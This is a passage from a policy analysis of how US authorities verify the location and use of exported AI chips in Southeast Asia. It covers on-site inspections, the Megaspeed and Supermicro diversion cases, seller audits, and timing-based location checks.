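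| Independence | Little influence from the host's economic interests, but dependent on the company's cooperation | Each government can check the other's account | Independent of the company, but the host may want to protect an investment |

It is unclear whether Singapore took part in the June 2025 check there. The Ministry of Home Affairs names only BIS as carrying it out, while US agencies said that Singapore officials took part, according to The Business Times. Singapore may have wanted to keep its police investigation separate from the enforcement of US law. Both accounts could be true if its officials were present only as escorts.

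A joint visit seems best for an established data center, where the servers will probably still be there in three weeks and the hard part is comparing them with licenses, invoices and customer accounts. If officials suspect a shell company, surprise matters more, and local police with a warrant can arrive before anyone moves the servers. But if the host then reports only that it found "no irregularities", BIS cannot tell whether local officers read 1,250 serial numbers or only glanced into the room. BIS could reduce this problem by supplying the serial numbers beforehand and asking for photographs and a full list in return.

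### The license requirement for five countries

On November 19, 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it described as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The requirement covers exports, reexports and transfers within a country. BIS says the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

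The rule is interim and open for public comment until January 19, 2027, so BIS may still change it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that BIS, which has to inspect the data centers, said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule.

No license is needed for chips going to a company that is headquartered in the United States or has an ultimate parent headquartered there, but the shipments must be reported. Stan says the exempt American companies report monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the reporting falls to whoever exports, reexports or transfers the chips. The law firm's version is probably more exact, since it uses the rule's legal categories.

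The difference affects how much the reports can prove. BIS gets a figure from outside the data center if Nvidia or a server maker reports delivering 10,000 H100s to an American cloud company in Johor, but only another self-report if the cloud company files it. The exporter and the data center's operator may also be the same company, since a cloud provider can buy servers in the United States and export them to its own subsidiary. Either way, monthly reports would arrive six times as often as the half-yearly reports BIS planned for validated data centers, leaving less time for chips to disappear between reports.

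BIS also threatened countries that "tolerate evasion" with consequences including restrictions on imports from them, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the US export control system. Foreign companies or people involved could be added to the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports.

Under the 2022 policy on blocked checks, a company could be put on the Entity List because its government kept inspectors out. Import restrictions would hurt many more companies, including ones outside the chip trade, such as a Malaysian furniture maker, so even ministries with no interest in chips would have a reason to help. But BIS's summary gives no test for toleration. A government that finds 2,000 missing chips might reasonably worry that Washington will treat the discovery as proof of lax control rather than of good police work. The threat of restrictions could therefore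 make governments more willing to admit US officers but less willing to publish what their own inspectors find. BIS could reduce this risk by promising not to hold diversions against a government that finds and reports them.

### What inspectors can now check

Chips that arrive at a Malaysian-owned data center under the new rule should have a license naming the buyer and the quantity, which an officer can compare with the chips in the racks. If 2,000 H100s were missing, the operator could no longer account for them just by saying it had sold them to a company in Kuala Lumpur, because that sale would need its own license unless the new owner were American. The operator would have to produce that license or show where the chips were.

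BIS can also attach conditions to the licenses, such as regular reports or a right of entry. According to Soeriaatmadja, The Wall Street Journal reported before BIS issued the rule that the licenses would prohibit Chinese customers from using the chips remotely. Under that condition, an inspector could ask to see the customer accounts, although a reseller might still hide the final user.

Chips that were already in the five countries are harder to deal with. An operator does not need a license under this part of the rule to keep them, though the separate control on rented computing may affect how it uses them. Selling them now usually requires a license, but BIS may not have a complete record of where they were on November 19. The rule also has a 30-day grace period for some shipments already in transit, so a server that arrived in early December might be legal without a license. An officer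 would need the shipping papers to tell it apart from a smuggled one.

For American-owned sites, the exemption depends on where the company is headquartered. An inspector can't determine that by examining the servers, so BIS has to verify ownership through company records. Ownership can also change after delivery. If an American company sold its Johor data center to a local buyer, the site would lose the exemption even though the chips hadn't moved.

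The work could soon require more staff than BIS has. Malaysia has 117 approved data center projects, some still under construction. If BIS made one two-day visit to each every year, the visits would take 234 working days, or about one officer's working year. Two days would be enough to check only a sample at a large site, since a full count of the hypothetical data center would take 13 days.

### How the governments answered

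In response, Johari told Malaysia's operators on November 18 to comply, but he also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on providing data center services to third parties, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). His ministry would notify all 117 projects once it had official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

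Singapore was more reserved. Two of its ministries said they were "studying the details of this new measure carefully" and consulting affected companies and US authorities (Xinhua, *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls*, 2026). The next day, Singapore and the United States agreed to follow up on arrangements for continued "trusted access" to American technology (CNA, *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*, 2026).

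Ang reported that Indonesia was also reviewing the rule and asking companies how it might affect investment, and that the Thai vice minister said her country was prepared for it. Ang's article covers only Southeast Asia, and Brazil's position remains unclear.

On December 1, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia could accept US conditions on American companies but would not agree to similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His examples concerned chips that companies make in Malaysia, whereas the new license requirement is for chips sent there, so it is unclear how far his objection applies to data centers.

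If it applies, it conflicts with the structure of the rule, which exempts American companies and puts the burden on everyone else. BIS can require licenses without Malaysia's agreement, but it needs Malaysia's consent to send an officer into a Malaysian- or Chinese-owned building. Anwar was still weighing his response on December 6. He called the restrictions "quite worrying" but said the situation was under control for now and that Johari and another minister would assess the impact (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026).

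## Cases that tested the inspections, 2024 to 2026

BIS does not publish the results of individual end-use checks, so the best public evidence of how they work when a company may be hiding something comes from criminal investigations. Three such investigations, in Singapore and New York, concern AI servers sold to buyers in Southeast Asia. These cases are not typical, because each required someone to suspect a diversion first, and much of what the authorities allege is still unproven. As of December 8, 2026, Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor charged in New York, was the only defendant in the three cases publicly reported to have pleaded guilty.

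### Megaspeed of Singapore

Megaspeed rents out computing power on Nvidia chips. Its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix, imports its own servers and runs them in rented data centers, according to *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports* (Tan, 2026).

Megaspeed's ownership matters as much as the location of its servers. Senator Tom Cotton's *Cotton to Lutnick* (2025) described the company as a spin-off of 7Road, a cloud company owned by the Chinese government. Megaspeed's suppliers needed a license for every H100 they sold it, even for use in Malaysia, if a parent headquartered in China still controlled it. If it had become independent, they generally needed no license before November 2026.

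The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) made the US side of the case public on November 16, 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. BIS agents visited Megaspeed the same month and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation.

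The departments did not explain whether Commerce had asked Nvidia to stop selling or Nvidia had decided to on its own. The halt applied to Nvidia but not to every company with Nvidia servers in stock, and it did not affect chips Megaspeed already had.

When Singapore's investigation of Megaspeed became news in 2025, Nvidia told CNBC that it had visited several Megaspeed sites that week and confirmed what it had seen before, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news site. A spokesperson said that "Megaspeed is running a small commercial cloud" and that US export rules allowed this. The statement, as CryptoRank quoted it, did not mention the no-sell list. Nvidia may have stopped selling as a precaution once Commerce asked for its records, without having found anything wrong. But it did not say how many chips it saw, so outsiders could not check the visits against its sales.

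### What the June 2025 check could have shown

BIS made its check on June 24, 2025, and neither government has published the result. The Justice Department's later role suggests that the check did not clear Megaspeed, but Commerce was already suspicious before the visit.

The visit appears to have taken place in Singapore. BIS agents could read contracts and invoices there and question the chief executive, but they could not have seen the servers that Singapore police were tracing, which had passed through Singapore to Malaysia. Her answers may also have been of limited use, since the Ministry of Home Affairs says she misled Singapore police about her role.

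According to a photo caption in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, "U.S. workers" found Megaspeed's Nvidia orders still in boxes at Sedenak Tech Park in Malaysia. The caption doesn't give a date or explain who the workers were. The servers may have been in boxes because the building wasn't finished, as the photograph shows construction workers at the site. But boxed servers are also easy to send elsewhere soon after a visit.

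The amount Megaspeed bought would have made any visit hard. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) cites earlier reporting that it purchased more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. The 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized in October 2026 were worth about $400,000 each. If Megaspeed paid a similar price, then:

$4.8 billion ÷ $400,000 = 12,000 servers, or 96,000 chips at eight per server

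This is a rough estimate, and part of the total may have arrived after June 2025. But reading 12,000 serial numbers at five minutes each would take one officer 125 working days.

A quicker check is to compare the number of chips with the electricity available to run them. At an H100's 700 watts, 96,000 chips would draw about 67 megawatts, before counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. US officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centers could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. This mismatch seems to be the strongest publicly reported reason for suspicion, and finding it required no visit. It doesn't prove diversion, because the extra chips could have been in storage or in undisclosed rented halls.

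Even a perfect count of the chips would not have shown who was using them. According to Cherney, The New York Times reported that Megaspeed sent chips to Malaysia and Indonesia that appeared to serve customers in China remotely. In June 2025 BIS still treated rented computing power as outside the EAR, so an officer who found a Beijing company among the customers might not have found a violation. BIS closed this gap in November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) links the change to the Megaspeed affair.

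### Where the Megaspeed investigations stand

Singapore's police concluded in February 2026 that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed offenses over the server declarations. They gave her a warning for the inaccurate information, returned her passport and let her leave. The Ministry of Home Affairs says the police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since February 2025. Their absence limits the police's power to question them, one of the main advantages of a host-government investigation.

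Malaysian police have been investigating alleged chip diversion since April 2025, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin* (2026), but the home affairs minister would not say whether they had found evidence of it. AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry is working with customs to find out whether the chips those two companies imported later left the country. Customs officers can start from the number of chips in the import records, but they will still need to find the chips, because a smuggler is unlikely to have declared them for export.

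Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It said publicly on November 15 that Huang had left on August 30, 2025, and that its business was "legitimate and lawful", according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Evertiq reports that the company has also hired a US law firm to inventory all its chips.

An honest inventory could clear up a lot if the lawyers give BIS the serial numbers and let its officers test some of the machines. But Megaspeed is paying for the work, and a list made in late 2026 can't by itself establish where a chip was in June 2025. Neither Singapore nor the United States has charged the company.

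### The dispute over the delay

Cotton wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on October 13, 2025, asking him to investigate Megaspeed. According to the departments, Commerce had by then been investigating the company for at least nine months and had visited it in June. Either Cotton did not know about this work or he considered it inadequate.

The argument resumed when the departments published their timeline thirteen months later. Senator Maria Cantwell has challenged how Commerce handled restrictions on Megaspeed, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Crypto News Navigator reported that in late 2025, months after the on-site check, the United States had not put Megaspeed on any trade restriction list.

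There are decent reasons not to list a company during a criminal investigation. A public listing alerts everyone involved, who could then destroy records and move the servers, and Nvidia had already stopped selling to the company. But a listing would have bound every supplier, including server makers and resellers that had never heard of Nvidia's internal list. BIS could also have warned individual suppliers privately, and may have done so.

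Commerce's earlier delay is harder to defend. It opened the inquiry in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, at least four months later. Those records were the obvious baseline for any inspection, and Nvidia was still free to sell to Megaspeed in the meantime. Commerce may have been collecting evidence elsewhere, or may have wanted to avoid alerting anyone at Nvidia, but it has not said so publicly.

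The departments defended their record by citing 17 people charged in six semiconductor smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Congress can't tell from that figure how many of the prosecutions began with an inspection, or how many chips left while investigators were building their cases.

### The New York server prosecution

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to send American-made AI servers to China without a license. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* identifies them as Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice president of a US server maker; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office; and Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The department did not name the server maker, but eWeek's *Super Micro Execs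 Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that Supermicro confirmed its association with all three. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, put Liaw and Chang on leave, ended its relationship with Sun and said their alleged conduct had broken its rules.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro often assembled them in the United States and shipped them to Company-1 through its facilities in Taiwan. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user so that Supermicro would approve the orders.

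The $2.5 billion figure most often cited for the case is what Company-1 spent on Supermicro's servers in 2024 and 2025. The Justice Department alleged that at least $510 million of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. At $400,000 each, that would be about 1,275 servers in roughly three weeks, slightly more than the whole hypothetical data center holds.

The AI Diffusion Rule may explain the timing. From its compliance date of May 15, it would have required a license for sales to Company-1 itself, so anyone using a Southeast Asian buyer as a front had a reason to hurry until BIS dropped the rule.

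### What Supermicro's auditors and BIS saw

The first check was the paperwork, which prosecutors say failed because the people supplying it lied. The second was Supermicro's August 2025 audit of a warehouse that Company-1 rented. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China and that the defendants had set out non-working replicas in their place. The department says the defendants used thousands of replicas over the whole scheme.

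The audit seems to have been weak even apart from the replicas. The local broadcaster KION reported that, according to the indictment, Sun sent photographs and videos of the staged servers to one auditor, who was away from the site "enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer. If that is true, the buyer chose what the auditor saw.

The third check was a Commerce Department inspection. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared for it by putting new labels and serial numbers on some of the same replicas. They had time because they knew the inspectors were coming, which is a drawback of the appointments that BIS normally makes through an embassy.

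The Justice Department's release describes the replicas as an "attempt to pass" the inspection. It places the inspection after the August audit but doesn't give a date or say whether the inspectors believed what they saw. The published allegations support only the conclusion that people who expected a BIS visit thought replicas with the right stickers had a good chance of working, though some accounts treat the case as proof that dummy servers fooled BIS.

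Investigators obtained surveillance footage of the preparations. Prosecutors also rely on encrypted messages about quantities, destinations in China and ways to mislead Supermicro's compliance staff. Nothing in the March release indicates what first drew the investigators' attention, or that the August audit exposed anything. By the time of the audit, the $510 million of servers had been gone for about three months.

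### A guilty plea and a link to Megaspeed

In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts. Three were conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), and the fourth was obstruction of justice (Patel, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, 2026). The plea makes it very likely that a diversion scheme existed, but it does not prove what Liaw or Chang did.

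Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). His trial was moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel. The delay came after Liaw's lawyer reported that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might bear on the defense. Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the first charges.

On December 8, 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new indictment that added Shuwei Shao as a defendant alongside Liaw and Chang. They now allege that the diversion was partly "on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers" (U.S. Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). Shao is a Chinese electronics executive, according to PBS News (*Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips*, 2026). The equipment included servers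 with Nvidia's H200 and B200 chips, according to Faisal (*US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, 2026).

This is the most serious public allegation about Megaspeed so far, because it concerns servers physically going to China, which would be a violation whoever owned Megaspeed. It is still an allegation against three men. Megaspeed was also not necessarily Company-1, since a diversion on its behalf could have used another company as the buyer.

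If prosecutors prove the link, BIS agents will appear to have checked the wrong place in June 2025. They visited Megaspeed about six weeks after the $510 million of servers had allegedly gone to China. False documents named Company-1 as the end user, rather than Megaspeed's customers in China, and Megaspeed's invoices might not have listed those servers.

### Singapore's fraud case

Singapore's server case began with an anonymous tip. Home Affairs Minister K. Shanmugam told reporters in March 2025 that the tip did not come from a government, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia* (2025). He also said that the United States had made no request in the matter, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*.

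Police and customs officers then raided 22 locations on February 26, 2025, arresting nine people and seizing paper and electronic records, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). They charged three men the next day. The investigation covered 22 people and companies. Megaspeed seems to have been among them, since the Ministry of Home Affairs dates its Megaspeed investigation to the same month and refers to the same press conference.

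The officers were investigating whether buyers had broken promises to suppliers. The charge sheets, quoted in techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, allege that buyers told Dell and Supermicro the servers would go only to the "authorised ultimate consignee of end users". Singapore's officials thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips but did not say whether US export controls applied to them.

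Singapore has since also charged the chief financial officer of Aperia International, one of three related companies that police call the Aperia Group, according to Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In the fullest account, Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), police allege that between November 2023 and February 2025, three of the group's officers told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user.

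A fourth defendant, who allegedly controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, faces charges over two statements to Supermicro in November 2023. He allegedly said that his company would hold the servers and lease them to others. Most cloud companies could say the same, so the claim would not have looked odd on a form. But it was easy to test, because the company should have been able to show a visitor the servers in its hall.

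Police do not mention a visit by any of the three suppliers or by BIS. If there was none, nobody checked the allegedly false statements for up to 15 months, until an outsider reported them. The alleged rewards were large enough to make lying attractive. Police have barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, alleging that about S$38 million in criminal proceeds went into it. They have also seized about S$1 million in bank accounts.

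The raid did not find the servers. They had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said in March 2025 that investigators did not know whether they had stayed there. In November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs was still asking other countries for records. Prosecutors may not need to locate the servers, because they can try to prove that a buyer lied about the end user without proving who the real one was. BIS does need to locate them, because it can't recover or even list chips whose location it doesn't know.

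The latest charges, on November 13, 2026, were against a fifth person and two more companies (Singapore Police Force, *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case*, 2026). Five people and six companies have now been charged. A court could imprison the individuals but only fine the companies.

### What sellers' own site audits can establish

A seller has several advantages as an inspector. It knows the serial numbers, its engineers can recognize a machine that doesn't work, and it can withhold the next delivery from a customer that refuses an inspection. It can also visit a Malaysian data center without asking the US or Malaysian government. BIS has 11 officers for the whole world, so it has good reason to want sellers to inspect.

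The seller wants the customer to pass inspection. In New York, prosecutors allege that a co-founder in charge of business development went further and helped the customer deceive his own company's compliance staff. An auditor in that position is checking a superior's biggest account. Senator Elizabeth Warren raised a similar concern about Nvidia in a 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee. She wrote that it was unclear whether the reports and indictments had led Nvidia's board to examine or revise the company's customer checks, and asked its audit committee to reply by June 18.

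Some of the weaknesses are cheap to fix. A replica can carry a genuine serial number on a sticker, but it can't start up and report eight working chips. An auditor who picks servers at random and has them switched on doesn't need to test many to catch a large substitution. If a share *p* of the servers are replicas and the auditor tests *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is approximately:

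1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 250 of the 1,250 servers in the hypothetical data center are replicas, *p* is 0.2. Testing ten servers then gives a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, of finding at least one replica. The table gives the chances for smaller substitutions too, assuming that a replica always fails the test.

| Replicas among 1,250 servers | Chips missing | Test 10 servers | Test 20 servers | Test 50 servers |
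|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 200 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 125 | 1,000 | 65% | 88% | Over 99% |
| 250 | 2,000 | 89% | 99% | Over 99% |

If each test took 15 minutes, 20 servers would take five hours, which fits into an ordinary BIS visit. In the warehouse that Company-1 rented, where prosecutors say replicas stood in for servers already sent to China, the first test might have exposed the substitution. The auditor has to choose the servers and be present for the tests, because photographs from the customer are very weak evidence.

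A warehouse may not have enough power to run a server that draws several kilowatts. The auditor could take a few machines to a place that does, or ask why equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars apiece is sitting in storage. A cloud company loses money every week that a server stands idle. If several hundred servers are still in boxes months after delivery, the next order should wait until the customer has explained why.

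Random tests don't help if genuine chips are removed later. Tom's Hardware reports that some smugglers took the accelerators out of servers after an inspection. An unannounced return visit would be the natural response, and a seller could reserve the right to one in the sales contract. The seller would lose some goodwill, and perhaps some orders, by doing this, so BIS would probably have to require it.

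## Location checks built into chips and software, 2024 to 2026

A chip that is running and connected to a network can give evidence of its location every day, without anyone visiting the data center. The leading method times how long the chip takes to answer a message, since only a nearby chip can answer quickly. Brass and Aarne described this method for AI chips in an April 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require many foreign cloud companies to run software based on the same principle. Congress may soon order the Commerce Department to require some kind of check on advanced chips sent abroad.

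### Timing a reply

To begin the check, a landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number by computing a code that only the holder of a particular secret key could produce, then sends the result back. The server confirms that the right chip signed the number and records how long the reply took. Because each number is new, an operator cannot replay an old response. A non-working replica, like those that auditors allegedly saw in the Supermicro case, cannot reply.

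The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the chip can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. For a reply that takes 5 milliseconds:

At light speed: 300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 km

In fiber: 200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 km

The chip is probably much closer than either limit, because it spends part of the 5 milliseconds computing its answer and cables rarely run straight. The light-speed limit is looser than the fiber limit but safer, because it holds for every kind of connection, including radio links.

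Suppose an operator claims that a chip is in Johor, and the landmark server is in Singapore, about 25 kilometers from Johor Bahru. A chip in Johor could easily answer within 5 milliseconds. If the chip is really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, the signal alone needs:

At light speed: 2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds

In fiber: 2 × 2,600 ÷ 200 = 26 milliseconds

A 5-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen at either speed, but a slow reply proves much less. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, an operator can add delay but cannot make a signal travel faster than physics allows. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be in Shenzhen, or in Johor behind a congested network. The check is useful only if the operator has to produce a fast reply and is questioned after a slow one.

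The verifier must also choose carefully what signal speed to assume. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that fast private lines could make a chip seem to be somewhere else. This should work only if the verifier assumes the slower speed of ordinary internet traffic. At an assumed 100 kilometers per millisecond, a 26-millisecond round trip between Singapore and a chip in Shenzhen would wrongly place the chip within 1,300 kilometers of Singapore. Assuming light speed raises the limit to 3,900 kilometers, which includes Shenzhen.

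Several landmark servers can narrow the area, since the chip must be within range of all of them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes using past measurements from each server to estimate the most likely location. This estimate is more precise but depends on how the network usually behaves, whereas the light-speed limit holds on any network.

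### Keys, servers and regular contact

If someone copied a chip's secret key, a decoy in Johor could answer location checks while the real chip ran in Shenzhen. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Nvidia's public documents indicate that the key is stored on the chip, where it is hard to reach. But Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing system to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip. A well-equipped laboratory might extract the key, but each chip has its own, so a smuggler would probably have to repeat the work for every chip.

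The landmark servers must be close to the data centers, because every extra millisecond of delay adds 100 to 150 kilometers to the distance limit. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates that a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million. The higher annual estimate is close to the value of the 30 servers that Malaysian customs seized at Kuala Lumpur's airport in October 2026.

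The chips must also respond to location checks regularly, which they cannot do while packed for shipping. Timing checks would therefore not have caught the alleged Supermicro diversion in transit. They could still have produced a lead if someone had kept a list of the chips and a deadline for each one's first response. A missed deadline may have an innocent explanation, such as an unfinished building, but an officer can check whether the building is unfinished.

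Even a perfectly run check gives only a rough location. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is more than the distance between Johor Bahru and central Singapore, so timing might not establish which country a chip is in. If the hypothetical operator trucked 250 of its servers to a second site just across the border, the check could miss the move. It also would not detect a new operator or a remote customer if the chips stayed in place, so finding them requires customer screening.

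### Satellites, registries and seals

Other methods establish different things about a chip, and some of them can fill gaps that timing leaves.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Delay check | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Cannot identify the building |
| Satellite positioning | The receiver's position, often to within meters | Weak signals indoors, and false signals can fool it |
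| Registry of serial numbers | Which company should have each chip | Depends on honest records of sales and resales |
| Tamper-evident seal | Whether anyone has opened a server since the last visit | Someone has to come and look at it |

Unlike phones, data center chips have no satellite antenna, so to locate them by satellite, someone would have to add a receiver and make sure that it stayed with the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that GPS is vulnerable to false signals, though services that authenticate their signals, such as one on Europe's Galileo satellites, may resist them better.

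Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS keep a central registry of chip serial numbers and owners, ideally including resales abroad. This would give inspectors the baseline they have often lacked. BIS could then pick serial numbers at random and give the operator 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. As with random tests of servers, 20 requests would almost certainly include a missing chip if a fifth of the chips were gone. A courier could fly a smuggled chip back from Shenzhen within 48 hours, so a 24-hour deadline would be much better. Embassy staff would also have to recognize swapped serial numbers and fake chips.

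The requests should not disrupt a data center much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them per year. At that rate, an operator with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year anyway. The figure could also help BIS check operators' failure reports. If the same operator reported 300 dead chips in a year, that would be almost seven times the expected number. The study covered few chips, and chips under heavier use may fail more often, so a high count would not prove diversion, but it would be a reason to ask for warranty papers.

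Seals would help inspectors detect whether smugglers had removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. An inspector could seal a server after testing it and check the seal on the next visit. But repairs would break some seals, so the inspector would have to check each broken seal against repair records.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend running delay checks continuously and following up any anomaly with a video inspection or a visit. This would suit BIS because it has few officers abroad, and they could focus on data centers where chips had stopped responding to the checks.

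### Tests on real chips

In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated delay checks as highly feasible but two to four years away, with relatively low precision. A year later, Avellar and Grunewald listed them among the methods that companies and BIS could introduce in about one year. By then, developers had built a rudimentary version for the H100. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, also cites a demonstration on H100s as a reason to adopt the method. Neither Dorsey nor Avellar and Grunewald give an accuracy figure for it.

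*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, from June 2026, describes a method that identifies a rented chip by its physical characteristics instead of a secret key and uses timing to estimate its location. The test located an Nvidia B200 to within 79 kilometers in a region with many landmark servers, and an older V100, whose nearest reliable server was farther away, to within 298 kilometers. Either would be precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, at least when the company hosting the chip cooperates.

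Tee and Happel tested chip identification in more detail. Small manufacturing differences make even chips of the same model behave slightly differently. Their program has parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. That order is the chip's fingerprint. A new starting number, or seed, changes the race, so an operator cannot reuse an old result.

Researchers rented 24 Nvidia H200s through a cloud marketplace and ran a program ten times per seed on each chip, using two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. For each chip and seed, they used eight runs as the reference and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. When they took the better match from two runs, they identified the chip every time, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

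At 98.8 percent accuracy, a single round of checks on 10,000 chips would misidentify about 120 of them. The number could be higher because a larger group of chips would have more similar fingerprints to confuse. Tee and Happel acknowledge that they still need to test more chips and find out whether fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts and temperature changes.

The program's long run time is a more serious problem for checking location. Each run took about 2.9 seconds, and the server would have to separate that computing time from the signal's travel time. The fiber round trip between Singapore and Shenzhen takes 26 milliseconds, less than 1 percent of 2.9 seconds, so an operator who made the program run 1 percent faster could hide that delay. Tee and Happel recognize this risk in general terms and call for attempts to defeat the system before anyone relies on it. Until someone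 develops a much faster fingerprint, signing with a key seems the better basis for timing.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

*Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (Nellis and Martina, December 2025) reported that Nvidia had developed software to verify the location of its chips. Nvidia called the software "opt-in". According to Avellar and Grunewald, it estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs, and it was due to appear first on Blackwell chips.

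On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free, previously optional software, now called Fleet Intelligence (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia has given no start date, according to Voltgrid News, and the requirement does not cover American companies or foreign buyers that are not neoclouds. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* describes a related reported condition that cloud providers join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

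Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data center chips and combines reply times with telemetry, the readings servers send about their own condition, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The system is in actual use, but it covers only a small share of the chips in operation. Megaspeed alone may have bought around 96,000, based on its reported spending.

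The requirement should work best on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia, because Nvidia can refuse their next order if their chips stop responding. It will have less effect on a front company that buys once through a reseller and never installs the software. Nvidia could still check the serial numbers it has sold against the chips that respond, and ask its distributors about the rest.

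*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that US government auditors could use the software's tracking data. This would give BIS a record that the operator did not write. But Nvidia would still be checking its own customers, and it would have the same commercial interest in a good result that weakens other sellers' audits. BIS would need the raw timing data, including failed checks, to judge whether Nvidia followed up on suspicious results.

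### The Chip Security Act

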